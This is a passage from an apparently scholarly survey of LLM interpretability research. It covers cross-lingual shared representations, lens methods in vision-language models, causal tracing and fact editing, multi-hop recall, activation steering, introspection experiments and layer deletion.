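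*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tests the role of training data more directly. The researchers retrained models with different proportions of English and examined them with cross-layer transcoders, a variant of the transcoder whose features can write to several later layers. Shared representations formed even when neither English nor any other language dominated the training data. The researchers conclude that the architecture produces this sharing, but changing the training mixture doesn't isolate the architecture's effect. A network of any architecture might share concepts to save space if it has to learn many languages with a limited number of parameters.

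Intervening on a small set of frequently active language features in the final layers could also change the output language. This supports the idea that the model sets the language of its answer late, after it has computed much of the content.

Studies of circuits, the connected components that carry out a task, also find overlap between languages. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, according to a summary by Willison (2025).

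Information shared between languages can also remain close to the output. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024), Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied how Gemma 2B makes verbs agree with their subjects in English and Spanish. One attention head writes whether the subject is singular or plural, using the same direction in the model's activations for both languages, and a few neurons in the final MLP blocks read this signal. The last layers may therefore use some language-independent information even while they choose a word in a particular language.

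### Sums and program code

Wu and colleagues also compared sums written in digits with sums written in words. In Llama models, "5+3" and "five plus three" had similar hidden states, which is unsurprising because the embeddings of "5" and "five" are already similar. Expressions with different numbers but the same value, such as "5+3" and "two plus six", also had more similar hidden states than expressions with different values.

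This second result suggests that the model represents the value, but a simpler explanation is possible. The second number in each expression had only one digit, so the first numbers of two additions with the same result must be within eight of each other, while those of additions with different results can be much further apart. Some of the similarity could therefore come from the first numbers being similar in size.

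When Llama-3 had to supply a missing number, the logit lens gave the digit and the English word similar probabilities until about layer 25 of 32, after which the digit dominated. Llama-2 showed a similar pattern on Python code. After a comma in a list such as "[1.0, 2.0,", the middle layers were closer to "and", as if the list were an English sentence, while the final layers were closer to the actual next token. This held on average across 6,923 commas. Before the arguments of a function such as "range", the early and middle layers were closer to the argument's name, such as "start" or "end", than to the expression the programmer had written.

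Wu and colleagues tested whether models use this shared content by steering Spanish and Chinese text with an English vector. They took the difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" at an intermediate layer and added it while Llama-3 continued the texts. The English pair changed the sentiment about as effectively as the equivalent pair in the text's own language, and usually did little harm to fluency. They used hidden states because the unembedding vectors for "Good" and "Bad" might already differ in the same direction as those for the Spanish words "Bueno" and "Malo", so success with those vectors might only have shown that the vocabularies are aligned across languages.

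In the arithmetic test, Wu and colleagues started with a prompt like "4=1+", which the model would normally complete with "3". At layer 25 of Llama-3, they added the direction from "three" to "two", taken from English text. At the best strength, the model wrote "2+1" in more than 90 percent of cases, so the equation remained correct. They take the extra "+1" as evidence that the change affected the model's reasoning. But simply forcing the model to write "2" might have the same effect, because it could then add the missing 1 based on the text "4=1+2". Without that control, the experiment shows only that a direction from English words can change which digit the model writes.

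### Objects in images

Vision-language models can receive the same meaning as text or as an image, which differ more in form than two languages do. A vision encoder divides an image into patches and processes them in its own layers. A small network, the connector, then converts the results into vectors that the language model, or decoder, processes much like text tokens. Images therefore go through an early stage with its own weights, which text skips. The name "sensory" fits this encoder better than the first layers of a text-only model.

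Wu and colleagues showed LLaVA, a vision-language model from 2023, images of a single colour. In the decoder's intermediate layers, the hidden states for up to about 20 percent of image patches were closer to the correct colour word than to any other token in the vocabulary. They also tested whether Chameleon, another vision-language model, uses this similarity. In images with two colours, they replaced the hidden states for one colour with a direction made from English colour words. The model then named both the new colour and the unchanged one in up to about 80 percent of the 48 cases. The unchanged colour served as a control, because simply pushing the model to say "red" could have affected both answers.

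Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the Jacobian lens to the vision encoder by measuring how a small change to an image patch affects the decoder's final hidden states. At first, the lens produced words like "photo" and "image" for almost every picture, so they subtracted the average hidden state for a set of ordinary photographs from each new picture's hidden state before reading it.

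Researchers gave Qwen3-VL-8B 128 photographs of 32 kinds of object, with no accompanying question. The objects' names became readable towards the end of the encoder and stayed about as readable through the connector. They became less readable at the start of the decoder, then more readable in later layers than they had been in the encoder. If the drop is real, the decoder's early layers change the form of visual information before the middle layers can use it, even though the encoder has already recognized the object.

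The drop could also come from how Huang and Wang built the lens. In the encoder and connector, they averaged the effects of image patches only. In the decoder, they gave equal weight to three kinds of token:

J(decoder) = [J(image tokens) + J(text tokens) + J(formatting tokens)] / 3

If image and text tokens represent the same object along different directions in the early decoder, this average may fit neither. Readability drops just where the method changes. The number of remaining layers can't fully explain this, because a change in the encoder has to pass through even more layers. Fitting a decoder lens to image tokens alone would help show whether the model or the averaging causes the drop.

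A concept seems to become readable in earlier layers when it appears as text than when it appears only in an image. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B described a picture that contained a suitcase. The concept was readable in the decoder's middle layers before the model wrote "suitcase", and also in earlier layers once the word was in the text. Country names in Claude's early layers followed the same pattern.

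Questions about an image also affect the middle layers more than the early ones. Huang and Wang asked about three objects in each of 100 photographs without naming them, for instance by describing their positions. They counted a layer as successful on a photograph if the requested object ranked above the other two for all three questions. A ranking that ignored the question would always fail this test. The success rate was close to zero in the early decoder layers and rose sharply in the middle ones. It rose much less when a grey image replaced the photograph, so most of the effect depended on what was in the picture.

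Nine models from the Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3 families had broadly similar profiles for answers and for selecting the requested object. Profiles for object names were less consistent, and the names were hard to read throughout one DeepSeek model. Gemma's lens directions also lacked the clear blocks of similar layers found in the other two families. Huang and Wang report that concepts become readable inside each model's workspace. The rise in readability is real evidence, but some of its agreement with the workspace boundaries is built into the method, because they set those boundaries partly from the same kind of readability curves.

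They also tested whether the model uses a concept it recognizes in an image. When the image showed a Canadian flag, swapping the single lens directions for "Canada" and "Australia" made the model name Australia as the country, but it still gave Ottawa as the capital. Replacing the state's content along 25 directions per country, including those for related words such as "maple", changed the capital to Canberra. A concept from an image may therefore spread over many word directions, and a lens that tracks only its name can miss part of it. They edited every decoder layer, so the experiment shows that the model uses the concept but not at which depth.

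### Comparing language models with vision models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* tests whether separate models arrange concepts in similar ways. It uses CKA to compare the lens directions of 1,456 words across 23 language models. The similarity between models from different families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87 percent depth. Shuffling the words reduced it to almost zero.

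The late peak in this profile does not necessarily contradict the idea that the middle layers are the most universal, because CKA here compares how directions affect the output, while Wu and colleagues compared the hidden states that different inputs produce. Every lens direction is partly derived from the unembedding vectors, which alone have a similarity of 0.64. After the researchers removed that contribution, the similarity still rose with depth, from 0.40 to 0.54. The effects of concepts may therefore be most similar across models in late layers, even if each model's hidden states depend least on wording in the middle layers.

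The researchers then fitted a rotation to turn directions in the middle of a text-only Llama model into directions in the last layer of Qwen3-VL-2B's vision encoder. They used 1,446 words, which did not include "dog" or "elephant". They rotated Llama's direction from "dog" to "elephant" and added it to the left half of a picture of two dogs. Qwen's output then described an elephant on the left and a dog on the right. Across 24 pairs of objects and four language models, this kind of change worked in 92 percent of tests, compared with less than 0.1 percent without steering.

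The result supports the finding that objects are already recognizable at the end of the encoder. It doesn't show that the encoder developed this arrangement without language, because Qwen learned from images paired with text. The lens also measures the encoder's directions by their effects on the decoder's words.

To remove the influence of text, the researchers tested 19 image classifiers trained only to assign pictures to 1,000 numbered categories. Rotated directions from language models multiplied the odds of the intended category relative to the others by about 20. Measured in log odds, this was only 23 percent of the effect of the classifier's own direction, and about two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories. The shared arrangement therefore seems real but coarse, separating broad kinds of object better than similar ones. Vision models trained without category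 labels showed no such agreement in their lens directions, though their hidden states resembled those of language models. The agreement may depend on training a model to name or classify what an image shows.

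## Editing a concept at a chosen depth

Huang and Wang edited every decoder layer at once when they turned "Canada" into "Australia". In a layer sweep, the researcher instead makes the same edit at one layer at a time, reruns the model each time, and plots the effect on the answer against the layer:

effect(l) = P(new answer, with the edit after layer l) − P(new answer, without the edit)

The effect of an edit at layer 20 depends on both what layer 20 contains and what the layers above it compute afterward. The peak of this curve is therefore not necessarily the layer where the concept forms.

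### Why an edit stops working

Suppose a 48-layer model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". A researcher runs it on the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower, saves the hidden state at "Tower", and puts it in place of the state at "Needle". The model predicts the city at the last word, "of", and only attention can carry information there from "Needle". Suppose ten attention blocks, in layers 26 to 35, each copy the city once with equal weight. An edit after layer l reaches only the blocks above l:

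| Edit after layer | Copies of "Seattle" at "of" | Copies of "Paris" at "of" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 10 | Paris |
| 25 | 0 | 10 | Paris |
| 30 | 5 | 5 | Undecided |
| 33 | 8 | 2 | Seattle |
| 35 | 10 | 0 | Seattle |

By layer 35 the edit has no effect, although the state at "Needle" may still contain a city that a probe could read. The fall in the curve shows at which layers the information left the subject. An edit at "of" gives roughly the opposite curve. It has little effect before layer 26, when the state there contains no city, and it determines the answer after layer 35.

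The curve for the subject also rises over the early layers. Replacing only the embedding of "Needle" turns the name into "Space Tower", which may not suggest Paris at all. The edit works better once the early layers have combined the words of each name at its last token. After that, the curve can stay flat for many layers. It would look much the same whether the model recalled "Paris" at layer 12 or layer 22, because any state in that range gives the later layers enough information to produce the answer.

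### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a sweep called causal tracing to look for facts in GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2. Their method compares three runs. The clean run uses an ordinary prompt. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the answer. The last run keeps the noise but restores a single hidden state, at token i and layer l, to its clean value. They then calculate

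total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect(l, i) = P(corrupted, with one state restored) − P(corrupted)

where P is the probability of the correct answer. Over 1,000 facts, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token after layer 15, or 31 percent depth, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the total. Restoring the last token of the prompt in the final layers also worked well, as expected, since the model makes its prediction from that state.

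The middle-layer effect seems to come mainly from the MLP blocks. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues also restored a hidden state while keeping the MLP outputs at that token corrupted. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. A clean state in a low layer therefore helps because later MLP blocks process it. This test is better evidence of where that processing happens than the peak at layer 15.

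Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP blocks store facts, and they tested this by changing the weights. Their method, ROME, treats an MLP matrix as a memory that returns a value for each key. It makes a small change to the matrix so that, for example, the key for "Pierre Curie" returns a value that makes the model output that he worked in medicine. Edits at the subject's last token generalized best to rephrased prompts at layer 18, close to the peak found by tracing.

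The pattern differs somewhat in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a strong effect from attention in GPT-J's earliest layers, probably because the model is recognizing a name made of several tokens. Freezing attention at the subject barely changed the results for later states, so attention there doesn't seem important for recalling the fact.

### From many attributes to one answer

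Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how models use the subject of a prompt to retrieve a fact. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete correctly with "Apple". They prevented the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens in a small group of neighbouring layers, and repeated this at different depths. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words, which state the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before the answer is retrieved from the subject.

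Meanwhile, the subject's hidden state accumulates far more information than the model needs to complete the prompt. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, applying the logit lens to the last token of "Iron Man" yields "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Geva and colleagues counted how many of the lens's top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. Cancelling the updates from early MLP blocks lowered the share at layer 40 by about 88 percent, while cancelling attention updates lowered it by less than 30 percent. The logit lens could be partly responsible for the low counts in early layers, but it is harder to explain the effect of cancelling MLP updates that way.

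Attention then selects one attribute. In 68.2 percent of the prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top token in some attention block's update to the last token. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state at that point, so attention does more than copy the most prominent attribute. When Geva and colleagues gave the later attention blocks an early version of the subject's state, attention selected the answer this way up to 50 percent less often. This is good evidence that extraction depends on the earlier enrichment, and it fits Lei and Cooper's suggestion that models recall related facts together and then narrow them down. The sweep shows which direct connections matter, but a blocked word can still influence the answer through other tokens or layers.

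### The best layer to edit a fact

The success of ROME seemed to confirm that causal tracing finds where a model stores its facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this for individual facts instead of averages. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they compared each layer's tracing effect with how well ROME could insert a false answer at that layer:

rewrite score = [P(false answer, after) − P(false answer, before)] / [1 − P(false answer, before)]

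The score is 1 if the edit makes the model certain of the false answer and 0 if it changes nothing. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

These percentages probably exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so much of the variation may come from failures there, leaving little for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other measures of success, including performance on rephrased prompts. Across four editing methods and several tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing explained at most a further 3.2 percent of the variation.

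Averages can hide this lack of a relationship. Suppose three facts trace most strongly to layers 5, 10 and 15, and ROME works best at layer 10 for all of them. The average traced layer matches the best layer to edit, but knowing where a particular fact traces to doesn't help you choose where to edit it.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from others. For example, suppose the MLP blocks in layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the score for "Seattle". An edit to the block in layer 6 that leads to an extra 8 for "Paris" can change the answer without changing those later blocks. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the original fact was stored at the edited layer. This objection is less of a problem for causal tracing as a measure of which hidden states carry a fact. It mainly means that causal tracing and a successful edit together don't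 show which weights store the fact.

### When the first step comes too late

To answer a two-step question, a model has to finish the first step while it still has layers left for the second. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model first has to identify John Lennon, the bridge between the two facts, and then Yoko Ono. The researchers removed questions that the model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer", since those might not require both steps.

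To read a hidden state, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model describe whatever it is given, and checked whether the description named the bridge or the answer. They looked for the bridge at "Imagine" and for the answer at the last token. The table gives the average layer at which each first became readable, in cases where it did:

| Model | Layers | Bridge, question answered correctly | Bridge, question failed | Answer, question answered correctly |
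|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

The bridge appears before the answer in every model. Biran and colleagues suggest that models fail on questions when the bridge appears too late, because the remaining layers may not contain the second fact. The timing supports this only weakly. On failed questions, the bridge appeared later in four of the six models but slightly earlier in the other two, and the delay reached three layers only in Llama 3 8B. The reading method could also place the bridge too early, because the prompt that describes the hidden state runs through its own layers, and these might retrieve the performer of "Imagine" even if the original state did not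 yet encode it.

Biran and colleagues also tried giving the model more processing through a technique called back-patching. They took the hidden state at a later layer, inserted it at the same token in an earlier layer, and let the run continue. If the state after layer 20 replaces the state after layer 8, the model processes it with layers 9 to 20 a second time, much as looped models reuse their layers by design. Back-patching produced the right answer for 32 to 66 percent of the questions the model had originally answered wrong, depending on the model and the token.

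Those rates are a best case, because a question counted as rescued if any pair of layers worked. A 40-layer model has about 780 such pairs. If each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of producing the answer by accident, about 54 percent of the questions would be rescued by accident (1 − 0.999⁷⁸⁰). Real pairs aren't independent, and the successful ones clustered in particular layers, so accident is unlikely to explain all the rescues. Inserting unrelated hidden states at the same pairs of layers would show how often accidental rescues occur. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't yet a practical method, since we don't know in advance which pair to use.

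The order of the steps is less clear at the last token. In three of the six models, the answer became readable there before the bridge did, on average. This could happen if the model uses Lennon at "Imagine" and sends only the result onward. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues against a strict sequence, proposing instead that early layers recall many related entities at once, including possible answers, and later layers select among them. Back-patching would then work by strengthening a weak early recall of the answer. A second pass should help under either explanation, so back-patching can't distinguish them. Swapping Jacobian-lens directions in Claude gave stronger evidence for separate steps, at least in that model, because changing the link took effect earlier than changing the answer.

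Later studies suggest that how a model represents the bridge entity matters, as well as the layer where it appears. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), transformers that had learned both facts separately failed to connect them in new combinations. A transformer can learn to produce "Lennon" as an answer without learning that it is the same entity as "Lennon" in a question. Adding training examples that map each bridge entity to itself helped the models connect the facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) replaced the bridge entity's hidden state at layer 5 with its state from another context, and concluded that models learn to combine facts as the entity's representations in different contexts become more alike.

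*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) then tested at which depth a new fact should match the form that the second step uses. In Qwen2.5, the second step reads the bridge from layer 10 to layer 24. Matching the form at layer 10 gave an accuracy of 0.57 to 0.59, because the bridge had drifted away from that form by layer 24. Matching it at layer 24 gave 0.62 to 0.71. Training the model to match at layer 24 also changes the layers below, so this result doesn't show that late edits to a single hidden state are better.

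### The best depth for steering

Steering usually aims to change a general behaviour rather than a fact. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) describes a common method. Researchers collect many pairs of texts, one that shows the behaviour, such as flattering the user, and one that doesn't. At a chosen layer, they average the differences between the paired hidden states, then add a multiple of that average to the hidden state at every token after the prompt. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) repeats this at every layer of three Llama 2 models, using a separate average for each layer.

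The most effective layers tend to be near the middle or a little before it. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) found that the best layer was 15 in Llama 3 8B (about 47 percent depth) and 29 in Llama 3 70B (about 36 percent). According to *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), the best layers were between 35 and 52 percent depth in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but between 63 and 70 percent in Qwen2.5. In Llama 2, the best layer varied only from 11 to 13 across seven behaviours.

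Other methods and tasks give less consistent results. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) tested a different kind of steering direction in one model each from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The best layer for changing refusals was 20 in Qwen, 10 in Llama and 8 in Mistral. Even at these layers, steering pushed the model the wrong way in 71, 31 and 25 percent of cases, respectively. *TopoSteer* (2026) reports that in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, steering had almost no effect in early layers, helped at layer 15, and at some other layers made performance worse than no steering.

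Edits of the same strength are hard to compare across layers because hidden states usually get longer with depth as updates accumulate. A vector of length 10 is 20 percent as long as a hidden state of length 50, but only 5 percent as long as one of length 200. Adding the same vector at every layer could therefore make late layers look unresponsive just because the edit is relatively small there. *How Far Can You Steer?* uses a rescaled strength to make the comparison fairer.

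### Room for later layers to act

Steering can work best at a layer where nothing in particular happens to the concept. Suppose a 40-layer model builds a concept gradually, so that the match between the steering direction and the form that later layers use rises evenly from 0 at the input to 1 at layer 20 and then stays there. Twenty components respond to the concept, one in each layer from 17 to 36. If the effect of steering is the quality of the match times the share of those components still to come, then

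effect(l) = match(l) × (share of components above layer l)

| Steering after layer | Match | Share still to come | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 28 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 36 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The effect peaks at layer 18, where the concept is still forming but most of the components that use it come later. A probe would do best from layer 20 onward, including at layer 36, where steering no longer works. Real models don't follow this pattern exactly, and a direction added at the last layer can still promote a particular word. But a behaviour such as flattery affects many word choices, so steering it probably depends more on later layers responding to the direction.

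Some evidence supports each factor. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) measured how consistent a concept's direction was at each layer by comparing 500 difference vectors from different prompts and questions. Steering was more often effective in layers where these vectors pointed the same way, which supports the idea that the direction has to be well formed.

The evidence that an edit works better with more layers left to process it is more tentative. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used features from a sparse autoencoder trained at layer 50 of the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B. Steering with these features gave better results at layer 33 than at layer 50, and the researchers suggest that the extra layers after the edit explain the difference. However, they were studying how models resist and correct steering, so "better" partly meant that this correction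 was easier to see. They also acknowledge that they chose the layer after looking at results.

### Injection depth and noticing a thought

In experiments with injected thoughts, the model has to notice a concept as well as name it, which separates two effects that ordinary steering combines. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes one such study, which Anthropic first released in 2025. The test resembles the one that Gurnee and colleagues later ran with "lightning", but Lindsey used 50 words and injected them at different layers of several Claude models. To succeed, a model had to report that it noticed an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identify the word.

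Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general push towards "yes" is unlikely to explain the result. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a later layer, the model denied noticing anything, wrote the word in an unrelated sentence, and only then reported the thought. The later injection seems to have left too little processing for the model to notice the thought before writing the word.

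Lindsey took each direction from the same layer where he injected it, so the peak could reflect how well that layer represents the concept, how the later layers process it, or both. Varying the extraction and injection layers separately would help distinguish these explanations.

The best depth also depends on what the model has to detect. In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it more often accepted the word as intended if he had also injected "bread" into its hidden states before the reply. The injection worked best at an earlier layer than in the main experiment.

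*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports experiments that injected 500 concepts at different layers of Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer open model. Injection at layer 37, or 60 percent depth, gave the best overall results. The model detected injections most often when they were made in the middle layers. To test naming separately, the researchers started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, so it only had to name the concept. Its success rate kept rising as the injections moved towards the late layers.

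The components involved explain much of this difference. Without an injection, "gate" features in layers 45 to 61 push the model to answer "No". An injected concept activates many weaker features, most of them just above the injection layer, and these suppress the gates. Resetting the main gate features to their usual activity reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 percent, but naming only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent. The MLP block at layer 45 had the largest effect on detection of any block. A concept injected at layer 50 can't affect that block, but the model can still pass the concept on to the output. This is much more direct evidence that room matters than a peak in a sweep, though it comes from one model and one unusual task.

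A model with a low detection rate may still have information about the injection. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing a direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent at a lower injection strength, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into earlier parts of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model usually denied that anything had been injected, but the logit lens showed signs of detection in the residual stream that weakened in the final layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 points. With the original prompt, a sweep that scored only the model's written answers could have missed the effect at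 every injection depth.

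## Deleting and reordering layers

Patching and steering change a model's hidden states. Researchers have also changed the layers themselves, by deleting some or running them in a different order. Deleting one middle layer usually leaves a model's predictions on ordinary text nearly unchanged. If concepts depend on the middle layers, we might expect the model to fail instead. Either these layers matter less than the other evidence suggests, or deleting one is a poor test of how much they matter.

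### Why a model still runs

Written out in full, the final hidden state is the sum

h(L) = h(0) + F₁(h(0)) + F₂(h(1)) + … + F_L(h(L−1))

Deleting layer 20 removes F₂₀ from this sum. It also changes the input of layer 21 from h(20) to h(19), which affects every layer above it. The model can still run because h(19) has the same size as h(20) and already contains the embedding and 19 updates.

Deleting a layer therefore does both direct and indirect damage. Suppose layer 20 adds 0.5 to the score for "euro" and also writes "Italy", which leads layer 30 to add 4 more. Deleting layer 20 lowers the score by 4.5. But if ten layers each write a tenth of "Italy" and layer 30 responds in proportion, deleting layer 20 lowers the score by only 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

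Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) used similar reasoning in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* to predict which layers a model can lose. Deleting a layer should do little harm where the hidden state changes slowly, because the next layer still receives nearly the same input. Deleting one near the input should do more harm, because the change affects more of the later layers.

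### Deleting or swapping one layer

In 2024, Lad and colleagues tested every layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They deleted a single layer in one experiment and swapped two neighbouring layers in the other, so that layer 21 ran before layer 20, for example. They didn't retrain the models after either change. After a swap, both layers still contribute updates, but each computes its update from an input it didn't receive in training.

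Models with a layer deleted or two layers swapped kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions. That range can't apply to every layer, because deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions of all eight models. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. Changes to the middle layers did the least damage, and swapping those layers did less than deleting them.

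Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer extends the embedding by converting each token into the form that later layers use. Deleting it gives every later layer unfamiliar input, so the resulting damage doesn't show that the first layer contributes more to understanding a text than a middle layer does.

### The evidence for four stages

The deletions show that the layers at either end of the model differ from those in the middle, but not what each part does. Lad and colleagues used other measurements to study that, and a later version of the study extended these measurements to 16 models, including some from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

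The evidence for detokenization comes mainly from attention. Early layers attend mostly to the few preceding tokens, and attention becomes less local with depth. One head near the bottom of Pythia 2.8B carries information from the earlier pieces of words such as "refurbishments" to the last piece, but doesn't do this when the final tokens belong to different words. This fits the early neurons that respond to whole words. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that the decline in local attention could just mean that later layers attend to a broader set of tokens, so the decline alone doesn't show that the model has finished joining the pieces of words.

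To study feature engineering, Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Probe accuracy peaked near the middle of the stack, where the logit lens still spread probability over many tokens. They infer that the model represents the meaning before using it to choose a word. The rise in probe accuracy is good evidence that the meaning becomes readable, but the logit lens result is weaker evidence that prediction hasn't begun, because the lens is often inaccurate in middle layers.

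Prediction ensembling and residual sharpening depend on two kinds of neuron, which the researchers identified by applying the unembedding to each neuron's output weights. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens and have little effect on the rest, while suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of a few. Prediction neurons start to appear around the model's midpoint and are most common about 85 percent of the way through its layers. The logit lens's predictions approach the model's final ones fastest where prediction neurons become more common. In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, the MLP updates grow, and the model's predictions become more confident. Running some of the later layers twice makes the predictions even more confident.

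Lad and colleagues tested whether neurons work as an ensemble by selecting 32 neurons of both kinds in GPT-2 XL and training probes to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that read a group of prediction neurons did better than probes that read only one, and sometimes better than the model itself, though the comparison with the model is a little unfair because the probes only had to learn this one yes-or-no task. The advantage of groups over single neurons suggests that many components contribute to one prediction, which would also help explain why a model can still work without one of its layers.

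The neuron counts rely on the unembedding, as the logit lens does, so the rise at the midpoint may partly reflect where the hidden states start to match the unembedding. The model could begin preparing its prediction before the midpoint.

### Shuffling the middle layers

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, altered many layers at once. They worked mainly with the 32-layer Llama-2-7B, kept some layers at each end unchanged, and rearranged or removed everything in between. Averaged over several benchmarks, the changes ranked as follows:

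| Change to the middle layers | What it does to their updates | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | Keeps them all, computed from unfamiliar inputs | Least |
| Reverse order | Keeps them all, computed from unfamiliar inputs | More |
| In parallel | Computes them all from the same input, then averages the results | More still |
| Skipped | Removes them all | Most |

Performance declined gradually as each of the four changes affected more layers. Running layers in reverse order still worked better than skipping them. This is hard to reconcile with a strict assembly line, in which layer 15 can only use what layer 14 has just finished. But the middle layers are not interchangeable, because giving each of them the central layer's weights did more damage than skipping them.

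The parallel result is harder to interpret. Each layer's output includes its input, so averaging the outputs of layers 11 to 20 gives

h(out) = h(10) + [F₁₁(h(10)) + … + F₂₀(h(10))] / 10

Every update has only a tenth of its usual weight. Some of the damage may come from this weakening rather than from the loss of order. That could explain why running layers in parallel was worse than running them backwards.

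Nearly all the changes reduced performance most on school mathematics problems and science exam questions, and less on tasks that mainly test common sense. In one mathematics problem, the model with parallel layers was right to multiply $16.50 by 3 but got $50.50 instead of $49.50, and it made similar mistakes in the other multiplications. Sun and colleagues suggest that arithmetic is especially sensitive to the order of the layers. This is plausible because the model can write down its plan but has to do each small calculation within a few passes through the layers.

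The robustness also depends on the model. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama-2, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in order.

### Pruning and the choice of benchmark

Pruning removes layers permanently to make a model smaller and faster. To choose which ones to remove, Gromov and colleagues measured the angle between the hidden states before and after every block of n consecutive layers:

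distance = arccos(cosine similarity of h(l) and h(l+n)) / π

The distance is 0 if the two states point the same way and 0.5 if they are perpendicular. They removed the block with the smallest distance, then usually retrained the model briefly to repair the mismatch. In most models, the best block to remove was among the deeper layers but did not include the last layer.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy stayed fairly flat as they removed more layers, then suddenly fell to the level of guessing:

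| Model | Share of layers removed when accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

Other measures had no such safe region. The error in next-token prediction rose steadily with the number of removed layers, even after retraining. Llama-2-70B's scores on school mathematics and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell with any amount of pruning. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers are critical for stored knowledge and the deeper ones for reasoning.

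HellaSwag is a difficult case for this explanation because Gromov and colleagues call it a reasoning task, while Sun and colleagues use it as an example of a task for which understanding the meaning is enough. If we call a task "reasoning" because pruning harms it, we can't use the result to learn what the deeper layers do. The mathematics result is more convincing because those problems clearly need several steps.

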